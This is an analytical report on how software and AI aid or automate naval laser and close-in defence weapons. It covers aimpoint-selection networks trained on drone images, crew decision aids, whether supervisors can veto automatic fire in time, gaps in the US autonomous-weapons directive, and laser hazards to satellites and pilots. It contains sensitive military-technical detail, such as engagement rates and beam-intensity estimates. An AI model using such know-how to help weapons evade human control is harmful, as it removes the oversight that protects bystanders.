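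The controller was a rugged military handset that the Marine Corps also uses for a laser on a Humvee, according to Laser Wars' *The Xboxification of Laser Weapons*. The job was less manual than the handset suggests. Before the deployment, engineers had shown that Phalanx could pass its tracks to the laser, so the operator would not have to search the sky with a telescope.

Linehan (2025), in *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers*, an article for the U.S. Navy, describes a typical engagement. Once the telescope has taken over the tracking, the operator must find the places where the drone is vulnerable, a job with no equivalent on a gun. These places differ by type of drone, so the operator compares the picture on the screen with a reference image to identify the type. The operator must also judge the drone's pose, meaning which way it is pointing and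 how it is tilted, to find those places in the picture. Only then can the operator point the laser and fire. Distance and haze blur the picture and slow all of this down.

The National Interest's *How Artificial Intelligence Enables Lasers to be Weapons of the Future* lists other things the operator has to consider: whether to blind the target or burn through it, how much power will get through the air, how long the beam must stay on, and whether the ship has enough electricity to spare. The operator may also have to decide whether a gun or missile would do better. That is a lot to decide when a drone is half a minute away.

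Much less is public about HELIOS. Lockheed has said that an operator can aim at a drone's optical sensor, which is fairly clear evidence that a person can choose the aimpoint, though the system may also have a setting in which software chooses it. Nobody has publicly described the console or the steps the crew follows in an engagement.

DragonFire is planned to have one operator, in the ship's operations room. The tracking system holds the beam on the target, and Leonardo says its beam director keeps the laser precisely on a moving target. A caption in UK Defence Journal about an imagined attack by four drones, a fast jet and a small boat mentions "a series of steps" to establish the threat and the right response before deciding to engage. This implies a deliberate decision, but a person, a program or both could carry out the steps.

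Laser Wars predicts that as software improves, operators will use the handset less for steering and more to "authorize or abort decisions already generated by software." For a laser operator, the first such decision is likely to be the aimpoint.

### Teaching software to find the aimpoint

The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey is trying to automate the four hardest parts of the operator's job: recognizing the type of drone, judging its pose, choosing the aimpoint and keeping the beam on it. Its partners include Lockheed Martin, Boeing, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Navy's engineers at Dahlgren, who built ODIN.

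The researchers needed many pictures of drones, each labeled with the drone's exact pose, which are almost impossible to collect from real flights. They put a small titanium model of a Reaper, a large American drone, on motors that could turn it about three axes. A curved mirror and other optics made the model look to the laser's telescope like a full-sized Reaper miles away. This setup produced 77,077 infrared images, and Lockheed Martin generated another 100,000 by computer.

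The team then trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from labeled examples, on the computer-generated images alone, the laboratory images alone, or both. The network trained only on laboratory images made the smallest errors. Linehan's account doesn't make clear whether the test images came from the same laboratory. If they did, that may explain the result, because a network often does best on pictures that resemble its training set. "If we train on only clean pictures, it won't work," said Brij Agrawal, who leads the work.

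Estimating the drone's pose has been the hardest part. At long range an infrared image shows little more than a silhouette, and a drone flying toward the ship has the same silhouette as one flying away. If the software confuses the two, a beam meant for a camera in the nose might hit the tail. To address this, the team gave the network radar information about whether the drone was approaching, though in training they derived this information from the pose labels rather than from a real radar.

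Several studies from the school used a network to locate keypoints, recognizable places on the drone such as the nose and wingtips, and then calculated the pose from them. *Target Pose Estimation Using Deep Learning* (Nwokogba, 2023) used 600,000 computer-generated images as well as the 77,077 from the laboratory. *Utilizing the HRNet Algorithm for Aimpoint Selection and Pose Estimation* (Gaines, 2024) found that one network located the keypoints with high accuracy on both datasets, but the pose calculated from them was less accurate, and the left and right wings were sometimes reversed. Filtering the results greatly reduced the errors.

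*Application of AI for Automatic Aimpoint Selection for HEL* (Agrawal, 2025) later found that Keypoint R-CNN made smaller errors than the network Gaines had used. A filter that predicts the drone's motion also resolved the confusion over its pose. So the errors in the earlier studies seem fixable.

Drones the network has never seen are a harder problem. Agrawal measured the network's reliability by switching off random parts of it and repeating the prediction. If the predictions stay close together, they are probably reliable. For a drone outside the training set, the average error and the scatter of the predictions were both significantly higher. The network may therefore be less accurate against a new or modified drone, but a console could use the scatter to warn the operator not to trust the suggested aimpoint.

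By February 2025 the school's program was running in real time inside a tracking system at Dahlgren. The engineers planned to demonstrate automatic aimpoint selection that year on the Marine Corps Humvee. The operator would oversee the "semi-autonomous" tracking system instead of steering it. The first demonstration was meant to test whether the software could pick the right spot, so they didn't plan to fire a laser.

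None of this shows the crew whose drone it is. Linehan suggests that such software could speed up "determining friend or foe," but the network was trained to recognize a Reaper, which American forces fly. Recognizing the type helps when only the enemy uses it. Otherwise, the crew still needs the transponder, the data link and some knowledge of who is supposed to be in the area.

### Software that advises the crew

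Other projects leave the decision to the operator but try to speed it up. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), the Navy's engineering center, tested a simulated aid that showed the best aimpoint and suggested the next step. Twenty-six sailors took part, ten in a laboratory and sixteen remotely. With the aid, they disabled targets significantly faster, chose aimpoints more accurately and felt less stress.

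The results are encouraging, but the center published them in a news release that gives no times, error rates or effect sizes, and that quotes the aid's developer calling it "vital." The study is decent evidence that good advice helps a laser operator, but weak evidence about the effect of bad advice. The center lists unreasonable advice among its future tests, along with a "fast accept" option for when the aid's confidence is high. Tyler Ferro, who led the work, worried that sailors would either throw the aid away or come to depend on it too much to cope if it failed.

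Edwards (2021), in *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms*, studied a broader choice. A ship with a laser faces a mixed swarm, and the crew can set the laser to one of two policies. It can shoot the closest drone first, whatever it is, or it can shoot only the dangerous ones and ignore the scouts and fighters, which can't hurt the ship in this simulation. Edwards ran 273 simulated battles with random swarms and random policies:

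| Policy | Battles | Ship survived |
|---|---|---|
| Closest first | 161 | 106 (66%) |
| Dangerous drones only | 112 | 100 (89%) |

A program then learned to predict whether the ship would survive, based on the makeup of the swarm and the policy. An operator could compare its predictions for both policies and pick the better policy.

The thesis reports a final accuracy of 96%, but that figure comes from the same 420 battles that Edwards used to train the final version. In a first test on new battles, the program was right in only 60 of 69, or 87%. After more training it was again right in 60 of 69, but its mistakes were more dangerous because it predicted survival eight times when the ship was lost, compared with once in the first test. In some of those battles, the swarm used harmless fighters as a screen while the bombers got close, a tactic that appeared too rarely in the program's training.

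The ship survived 75% of the original 273 battles, so a program that always predicted survival would have been right three-quarters of the time on those. The gain from machine learning is modest. Edwards also didn't test whether operators with the program would beat operators who always ignored the harmless drones. That simple rule looks hard to improve on, provided that the crew can tell which drones are harmless, information that the simulation supplies automatically.

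The simulated laser was also implausibly good. It held off 300 exploding drones with only 10 kilowatts, while a rough calculation suggests that a real laser of similar or greater power could stop three or four in half a minute. Edwards describes the ship and its laser as simplified and unlike real systems, so the thesis is best read as a demonstration of a method.

The method automates something closer to engagement doctrine than to pulling a trigger, because the program would recommend a policy before the swarm arrived and the laser would then follow it. *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time* (Laird, 2016) addresses the related problem of assigning all of a ship's different defensive weapons during the attack. Assigning a laser this way becomes practical once the ship's central computers control it.

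### When Aegis controls the laser

A standalone weapon requires no separate decision about which weapon to use. A sailor who points ODIN at a drone has already chosen ODIN, and a Phalanx mount has only its gun.

HELIOS works differently because Aegis, which sends it tracks, also controls the ship's missiles. Each track therefore requires a decision about both whether to shoot and which weapon to use.

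The National Interest illustrates this with a group of approaching drones. The crew has to predict how well a Sea Sparrow missile, a laser and Phalanx would each work against them, and the predictions change every second as the drones move. For the laser, a design by students at the Naval Postgraduate School uses a series of checks to determine whether there is enough time, the air is clear enough, the ship has enough power, the laser can damage the target's material, and anything friendly is in the beam's path.

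A computer should answer most of these questions because it can do so faster and better than a person. But the decision to fire can then pass from the crew to the software in small steps that nobody would describe as handing it over. At first, the software displays its predictions and an officer chooses the weapon. Then the software recommends a weapon, and the officer nearly always agrees because he or she has no independent way to calculate dwell time. Later, the crew adds the laser to its engagement doctrine for certain tracks, and the software both chooses the weapon and fires it, while the laser mount only keeps the beam steady.

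There is no public evidence that HELIOS has gone beyond the early steps. Describing a laser as "integrated" is weak evidence of automation on its own. A Navy admiral told Navy Times in 2014 that the Ponce laser was "fully integrated" with the ship's combat system, but it still had one console and an officer who fired on command.

Centralizing the decision has safety advantages. A mount like Phalanx assesses a track mostly with its own radar and camera, while Aegis can use the ship's main radar, data from other ships and replies to electronic challenges. Aegis can also avoid sending a missile and a laser after the same drone. But one error then affects every weapon. On USS Gettysburg, a poor shared picture of the air contributed to missile shots at two friendly jets. If the same picture also directs the laser and the close-in missiles, they can't serve as an independent check on it.

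SeaRAM can also provide sensor and fire-control support to a ship's other weapons, according to the U.S. Navy. A mount that selects its own targets can thus also supply data to the central software, which makes the two harder to distinguish.

### Does the autonomy lie in the weapon or the software?

CSIS argues that the lethal decision increasingly comes from the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike, while people look for autonomy in the things that fly, such as drones. The Pentagon's definition depends on whether a system selects and engages targets by itself, and software that directs other weapons can do that. CSIS therefore wants the definition to cover any "agent" with this ability, whether it is in a munition or on a computer that commands one. Otherwise, the software that makes the decision could go without the testing and accountability that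 apply to the weapon.

On warships, a weapon's autonomy can come mostly from the software that controls it. The 21-round RAM launcher can't find a target and has little autonomy on its own, but with the Ship Self-Defense System it can go from detection to launch without an operator. CSIS writes that such software will "soon" act without a human in the loop, but it did so at sea in a 1993 demonstration.

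CSIS reads the Pentagon's current definition as depending on function, and that reading supports the best argument against a new one. If it is right, the definition already covers the software, because the "weapon system" includes the radar, computer, launcher and missile that together select and engage targets. In that case, the Pentagon needs to apply its definition properly, and a new one would add little. CSIS answers that officials still tend to classify a system by its munition. That is plausible, but CSIS names no system that escaped review for this reason.

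CSIS also goes beyond its own definition when it says the rules should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill." On a ship, that could include the filter that removes echoes from waves, since a mistake there might lead to a shot at the wrong object. A category that wide would do little to help reviewers decide where to look.

The weapon itself matters too. RAM can switch to a second target after launch, when the ship's software can no longer control it, so part of the target selection happens in the missile. The crew's ability to correct a software error also depends on the weapon. If Aegis wrongly fires a laser, an operator may have several seconds to switch it off, but if it wrongly fires a missile, nobody can intervene after launch. CSIS is right that looking at the weapon alone misses most of the automation, but an assessment of a ship's software alone would miss how much control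 the crew has left. Any useful assessment has to consider each pairing of software and weapon.

### Can a supervisor step in?

The case for automatic mode depends heavily on someone overriding the system when it makes a mistake. There is little public evidence on whether people can do this in time, and most of it is indirect.

Part of the problem is how quickly the weapons engage targets. Under the assumptions used for a 30-second drone attack, a laser engages a new target every eight seconds, Phalanx every five and a RAM launcher every three. One person supervising all three would face about 20 engagements in half a minute, or one every 1.5 seconds. People need most of that time just to press a button, even when they already know what to do. A crew should split the work among several supervisors, but each would still have to judge a target every few seconds without a break.

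A supervisor's veto is fairly believable when a laser is engaging drones. The laser is slow, which is a weakness against a swarm, but this gives the supervisor eight seconds per target and a close-up picture to look at. For RAM, a veto is believable only before launch, and for Phalanx firing at a fast missile, it is barely believable.

Evidence about attention supports the same conclusion. In the frigate simulation described earlier, students missed about one in seven aircraft that turned hostile. The supervisor must notice the reverse, that a supposed enemy is a friend, and this may be harder because the machine has already labeled the track as a threat. The long delay on Gettysburg after the first warning shows how slowly a crew can give up a belief that it is under attack, though it is not direct evidence about vetoes because no automatic weapon was involved.

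The Dahlgren study found that sailors worked faster with advice, but this finding is less helpful than it could have been because they might also have worked faster if they had stopped checking the advice. Faster agreement looks the same whether the aid is right or wrong, until the aid makes a serious mistake. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) treats such shared decisions as a safety problem in their own right, which seems correct, since the operator and the software could each perform well alone and still fail together.

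A fairly simple experiment would settle much of this. Researchers could put trained crews in charge of a simulated ship in automatic mode, have the system occasionally target a friendly aircraft, and count how many the crews save from each weapon. Navies may have done this in secret. The controls always let a human step in, but until someone publishes such a result, that is only weak evidence that a crew would manage to do so in an attack.

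## Rules on automatic fire and on shipboard lasers

American policy lets a crew leave a defensive weapon in automatic mode without first asking the Pentagon's leaders, and it treats lasers much like guns and missiles in this respect. Separate rules also apply to lasers because a beam that misses continues into the sky and laser light can blind people.

### What the American directive requires

The governing text is still the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It applies to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force," so it covers a beam that only dazzles a camera as well as a missile that destroys its target. It excludes unguided munitions, such as Phalanx's shells, but presumably covers Phalanx itself, because the mount selects the targets.

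Besides "appropriate levels of human judgment," the directive has more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the machine will perform, which the operator must perform, and how to switch functions on and off. The service must test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and retest it after changes.

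For a weapon that uses artificial intelligence, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. These requirements apply to semi-autonomous weapons too, so they would cover the Naval Postgraduate School's aimpoint software if the Navy put it on a laser. The reprogramming test is relevant to that software because its errors grew on drones outside its training set.

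An autonomous weapon normally needs high-level approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Among other things, these officials check how the design limits the risk to anything that isn't a target. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

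A service can't avoid the review by calling a weapon a prototype, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding. The directive therefore covers HELIOS and ODIN, even though neither is a program of record. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it does not cover laboratory work, according to Breaking Defense.

Senior review seems to have been rare, at least at first. Breaking Defense reports that in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. More recent practice is hard to check. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of "any particular weapon system".

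### The exemption for ship defense

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including operator-supervised ones that engage materiel targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." The weapon must be defending an installation or platform that has people on it. For a platform, the defense can be "onboard and/or networked," which would cover a launcher or laser that relies on another ship's radar.

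Because the wording contains an "or," either a single fast missile or a crowd of slow drones is enough. But the directive's glossary doesn't define "time-critical" or "local defense," and it leaves the meaning of "materiel" to the department's general dictionary. Missiles and uncrewed drones clearly qualify as materiel. A small boat is equipment too, but it has people in it, and an automatic shot at it is likely to hit them.

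SeaRAM in automatic mode easily fits the exemption when it defends its own ship against missiles, provided that its operators can override it as they can Phalanx. It fits one part of the definition less well, because operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, and nobody can recall a RAM after launch. The Navy could answer that the operator can prevent the launch and any that follow. That answer is reasonable if the operator has several seconds before launch, but weak if there are only one or two.

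A laser that fired automatically would qualify for the exemption on the same terms, if a navy built one. Suppose the crew of a destroyer set a 60-kilowatt laser to burn down any drone that met preset criteria. During an attack by ten drones, this would plainly be defense against saturation. The exemption is much harder to apply when the target is one slow drone that is only watching the ship, because there is no attack and the crew may have a minute or more to decide.

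If the laser only dazzled the drone's camera, a separate exemption would apply. Autonomous weapons that use "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" need no senior review, even without an attack or an operator who can step in. A laser that burns the drone meets only the non-kinetic requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon defines directed-energy weapons as using electromagnetic "rather than kinetic energy." But the exemption invokes the department's policy on non-lethal weapons, which is about limiting permanent damage, and a beam meant to burn off a wing does not fit that policy well.

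The same mount can therefore need senior review for one use and not for another:

| Intended use | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| SeaRAM firing automatically at missiles attacking its ship | Not needed |
| Laser automatically burning drones in a mass attack | Not needed |
| Laser automatically burning a lone surveillance drone | Probably needed |
| Laser automatically dazzling that drone's camera | Not needed |
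| Laser firing only at targets an operator selects, with no automatic mode | Not needed |

These are interpretations of the text, and the Pentagon has published no rulings on such cases. The distinctions bind commanders as well as designers. A regional commander needs specific approval before using a weapon outside the exempt categories, so a crew that used an automatic missile-defense setting for general drone hunting could break the policy without changing any equipment.

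The directive separately exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels." This exemption does not mention local defense or time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, the directive sets fewer conditions for an automatic gun on an uncrewed ship than for the same gun on a destroyer with 300 people aboard, even though the uncrewed ship has no one aboard to protect.

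In practice, the need for supervision limits automatic fire from uncrewed vessels. On a destroyer, the operator sits a few compartments away from the weapon, while the supervisor of an uncrewed vessel depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. A weapon that kept firing after the link failed would be hard to describe as operator-supervised, and the exemption would probably no longer apply.

Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, training and legal review. Officials must also document, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon doesn't need senior approval. These documents could be valuable, but the public doesn't see them. SeaRAM's history is a reason for caution about the testing requirement, because the Navy deployed it on destroyers without realistic operational tests when the 2012 version of the directive already called for them.

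### The revision ordered in 2026

In a memorandum on June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The update was meant to ensure that autonomous weapons "respect the chain of command and operational authorities," according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, whereas previously it had to reissue, update or cancel it only every ten years.

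The 90 days ended on September 3. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear how a revision would treat defensive systems. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without releasing it. Its visible work on autonomy that fall was on a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set dates for choosing the headquarters' commander and creating career fields in robotics. The article doesn't mention the directive, but that is only weak evidence about whether the revision was finished.

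Much of the argument over the revision has concerned AI models and attack drones. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Ship defenses have received much less attention, but a change to the general definitions would also apply to them.

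Critics disagree about what is wrong with those definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 version left key terms ambiguous, made some definitions worse and still let certain weapons skip senior review. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders mistook the review for a barrier to building autonomous systems at all. For ship defense, the complaint about ambiguity is stronger, because the Navy's main uses are exempt from the review, but how much it may automate against slow drones depends on the undefined word "time-critical."

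Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, calls for narrower changes. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. If a commander sends a swarm of drones after such a formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to it.

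RAM raises the same problem at sea, within seconds, when it switches to a new target because an earlier RAM has destroyed the first. If the operator selected the whole raid as a group, the new target was arguably part of that selection. If the operator selected only one missile, or the new object was never part of the raid, the weapon has selected a target that no person selected.

The directive counts homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, but only if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only selected targets. Firing into a clear sector of open sea would meet that condition better than firing near a friendly helicopter. A sentence on missiles that change targets would be useful in the new version of the directive, especially if newer versions of RAM divide targets among themselves.

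CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that directs weapons. Just Security raises a milder form of the same concern, that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon. Horowitz, who is less worried, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he and his colleagues had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology, and that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in the use of force into law.

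A defense official told NOTUS that under the existing directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The directive contains no such rule, and Phalanx in automatic mode fires without an operator approving each shot. The official may have used the phrase loosely to mean that a person is responsible. If the revision made it a literal requirement, however, the Navy would need an exception for automatic fire, or crews would have to approve each shot against missiles that leave them a few seconds to respond.

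Congress has started to ask for more information. A section of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 covers notification of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These notifications are unlikely to reveal much about ship defense, because an exempt weapon doesn't need a waiver. A Senate bill described by NOTUS would do more by making the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Those reports could supply some of the missing evidence on whether supervisors catch mistakes in time.

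### British policy and DragonFire

The British Ministry of Defence takes a looser approach. Its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set before the weapon operates. The ministry also states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any.

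The British policy sounds stricter than the American one partly because the two governments use the word "autonomous" differently. The Royal Navy's Type 45 destroyers carry Phalanx, which counts as an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. Under the British policy, a crew can provide the necessary human involvement by deciding when to switch on automatic mode and within what limits.

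The ministry uses ship defense to explain why it won't require a person to approve every shot. It argues in its paper that protecting a warship from hypersonic missiles might require a defensive system to detect the threat and fire faster than a human could react.

So the policy would permit an automatic mode for DragonFire, but the hypersonic example is a poor argument for one. A laser that must typically hold its beam on a target for about ten seconds has no realistic chance against such a missile. A large swarm of drones would be a better reason. The ministry hasn't publicly explained what human involvement it considers appropriate for DragonFire.

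### Keeping the beam off satellites

A shell or missile that misses falls into the sea within a few kilometers, but a laser beam keeps going, and its angle determines where it ends up. If a laser 20 meters above the water aims at a missile three kilometers away, flying five meters above the water, the beam reaches the water about a kilometer behind the target. A beam aimed up at a drone or a diving missile leaves the atmosphere.

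Suppose a 60-kilowatt laser with a 30-centimeter mirror focuses on a drone five kilometers away and misses. Past the focus, the light spreads out in a cone. At 500 kilometers, a common distance to a satellite in low orbit, the beam is about 30 meters wide. If 70% of the light gets through the air, the beam delivers roughly 60 watts per square meter, or about 4% of the intensity of sunlight.

That is harmless to a satellite's body, but a satellite that photographs the earth carries a telescope, which could gather the light and concentrate it on a tiny patch of the detector. An accident is unlikely on any one shot, since a satellite in low orbit moves at more than seven kilometers per second and would cross the beam in a few thousandths of a second. The Pentagon still wants to avoid one because the satellite might belong to anyone, including a nuclear-armed rival.

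The Laser Clearinghouse, a military office, uses a method called predictive avoidance. It compares where and when a laser will point with the known orbits of satellites, then identifies when firing would be safe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3225.01* (2008) required all of the Defense Department's laser activity, including routine operations, research and tests, to go through this office.

The procedure works on a test range, where engineers know the laser's position and can wait for a safe moment, but it suits a warship under attack very poorly because the attacker determines where the beam must point. A crew that waited for an outside office to clear each direction could lose all the time the laser left it to decide.

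The current version of the instruction, CJCSI 3225.01C of December 2025, sorts lasers into three categories by the risk they pose to satellites. Once the department has approved a laser weapon, a crew may use it in combat under the rules of engagement without further coordination. Training and tests may still require notifying the clearinghouse or coordinating with it.

The categories already appeared in the U.S. Space Force's *Laser Clearinghouse (LCH) Reports Handbook* (2022), which singles out Categories II and III as needing the involvement of the military's space headquarters. The handbook also includes templates for the spoken and electronic messages that laser operators and the clearinghouse must exchange.

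Protecting satellites need not slow the shot or prevent automatic fire in combat. People weigh the risk to satellites when they approve the weapon, much as they weigh other risks when they write engagement doctrine. Software on the ship could still keep the laser from firing when a known satellite is behind the target, but the crew doesn't need outside permission.

In practice sessions, laser crews may have to plan around the Clearinghouse by booking a time, restricting the directions in which they fire, or stopping when a satellite passes. Gunners also need a clear range, but they don't have to consider objects hundreds of kilometers overhead. Laser crews might therefore get fewer live shots, and those shots would be more predictable than a real attack, with a known target in an expected part of the sky. Simulators can fill some of the gap. Clearinghouse instructors taught a half-day class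 on laser deconfliction in December 2025. DEPS's *Laser Deconfliction* (2025), which describes the course, calls predictive avoidance "a critical piece of the testing process."

A laser shot cleared for satellites can still endanger aircraft behind the target. Aircraft are much closer than satellites, their positions are harder to predict, and they carry people.

### The ban on blinding weapons

An international treaty has banned blinding laser weapons since 1998. Countries adopted it in 1995 as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the United States and Britain have joined. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses, even if blinding is only one of several purposes. It defines such blindness as a severe and irreversible loss of sight.

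Whether the ban covers a laser depends on what its designers intended. ODIN is meant for use against cameras, and HELIOS and DragonFire are meant for disabling equipment. None of these purposes is banned, and the protocol expressly excludes blinding that is a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. A laser built to dazzle human eyes temporarily also falls outside the ban, though the same beam could do permanent harm at a shorter distance.

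But the protocol's second part matters more for ships. It requires governments to take all feasible precautions, including training, against permanently blinding people by accident. A laser can blind people even when its target is uncrewed. In the 60-kilowatt example, the beam is about a meter wide 20 kilometers from the ship. In air that transmits 70% of the light over every five kilometers, it still delivers around 18 kilowatts per square meter at that distance. The usual safety limit for long exposure of the eye at these wavelengths is about 50 watts per square meter, so a pilot looking toward the ship could receive hundreds of times the limit. The light is invisible, so it wouldn't make the pilot blink or turn away.

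A human operator can watch for aircraft near the line of fire and wait for them to pass. An automatic laser would need precautions built into its software, such as sectors where it may not fire and a check for tracks both at the target and behind it. That check would depend on the ship's air picture, which can fail, as it did on USS Gettysburg.

The American directive is weakest on automatic dazzlers. It exempts them from senior review because the beam is non-lethal and the target is a machine, but the beam might blind a pilot some distance behind the target. It is not publicly known whether ODIN is strong enough to do this. The legal review required for every such weapon could catch the problem if the lawyers consider who might be behind the drone.
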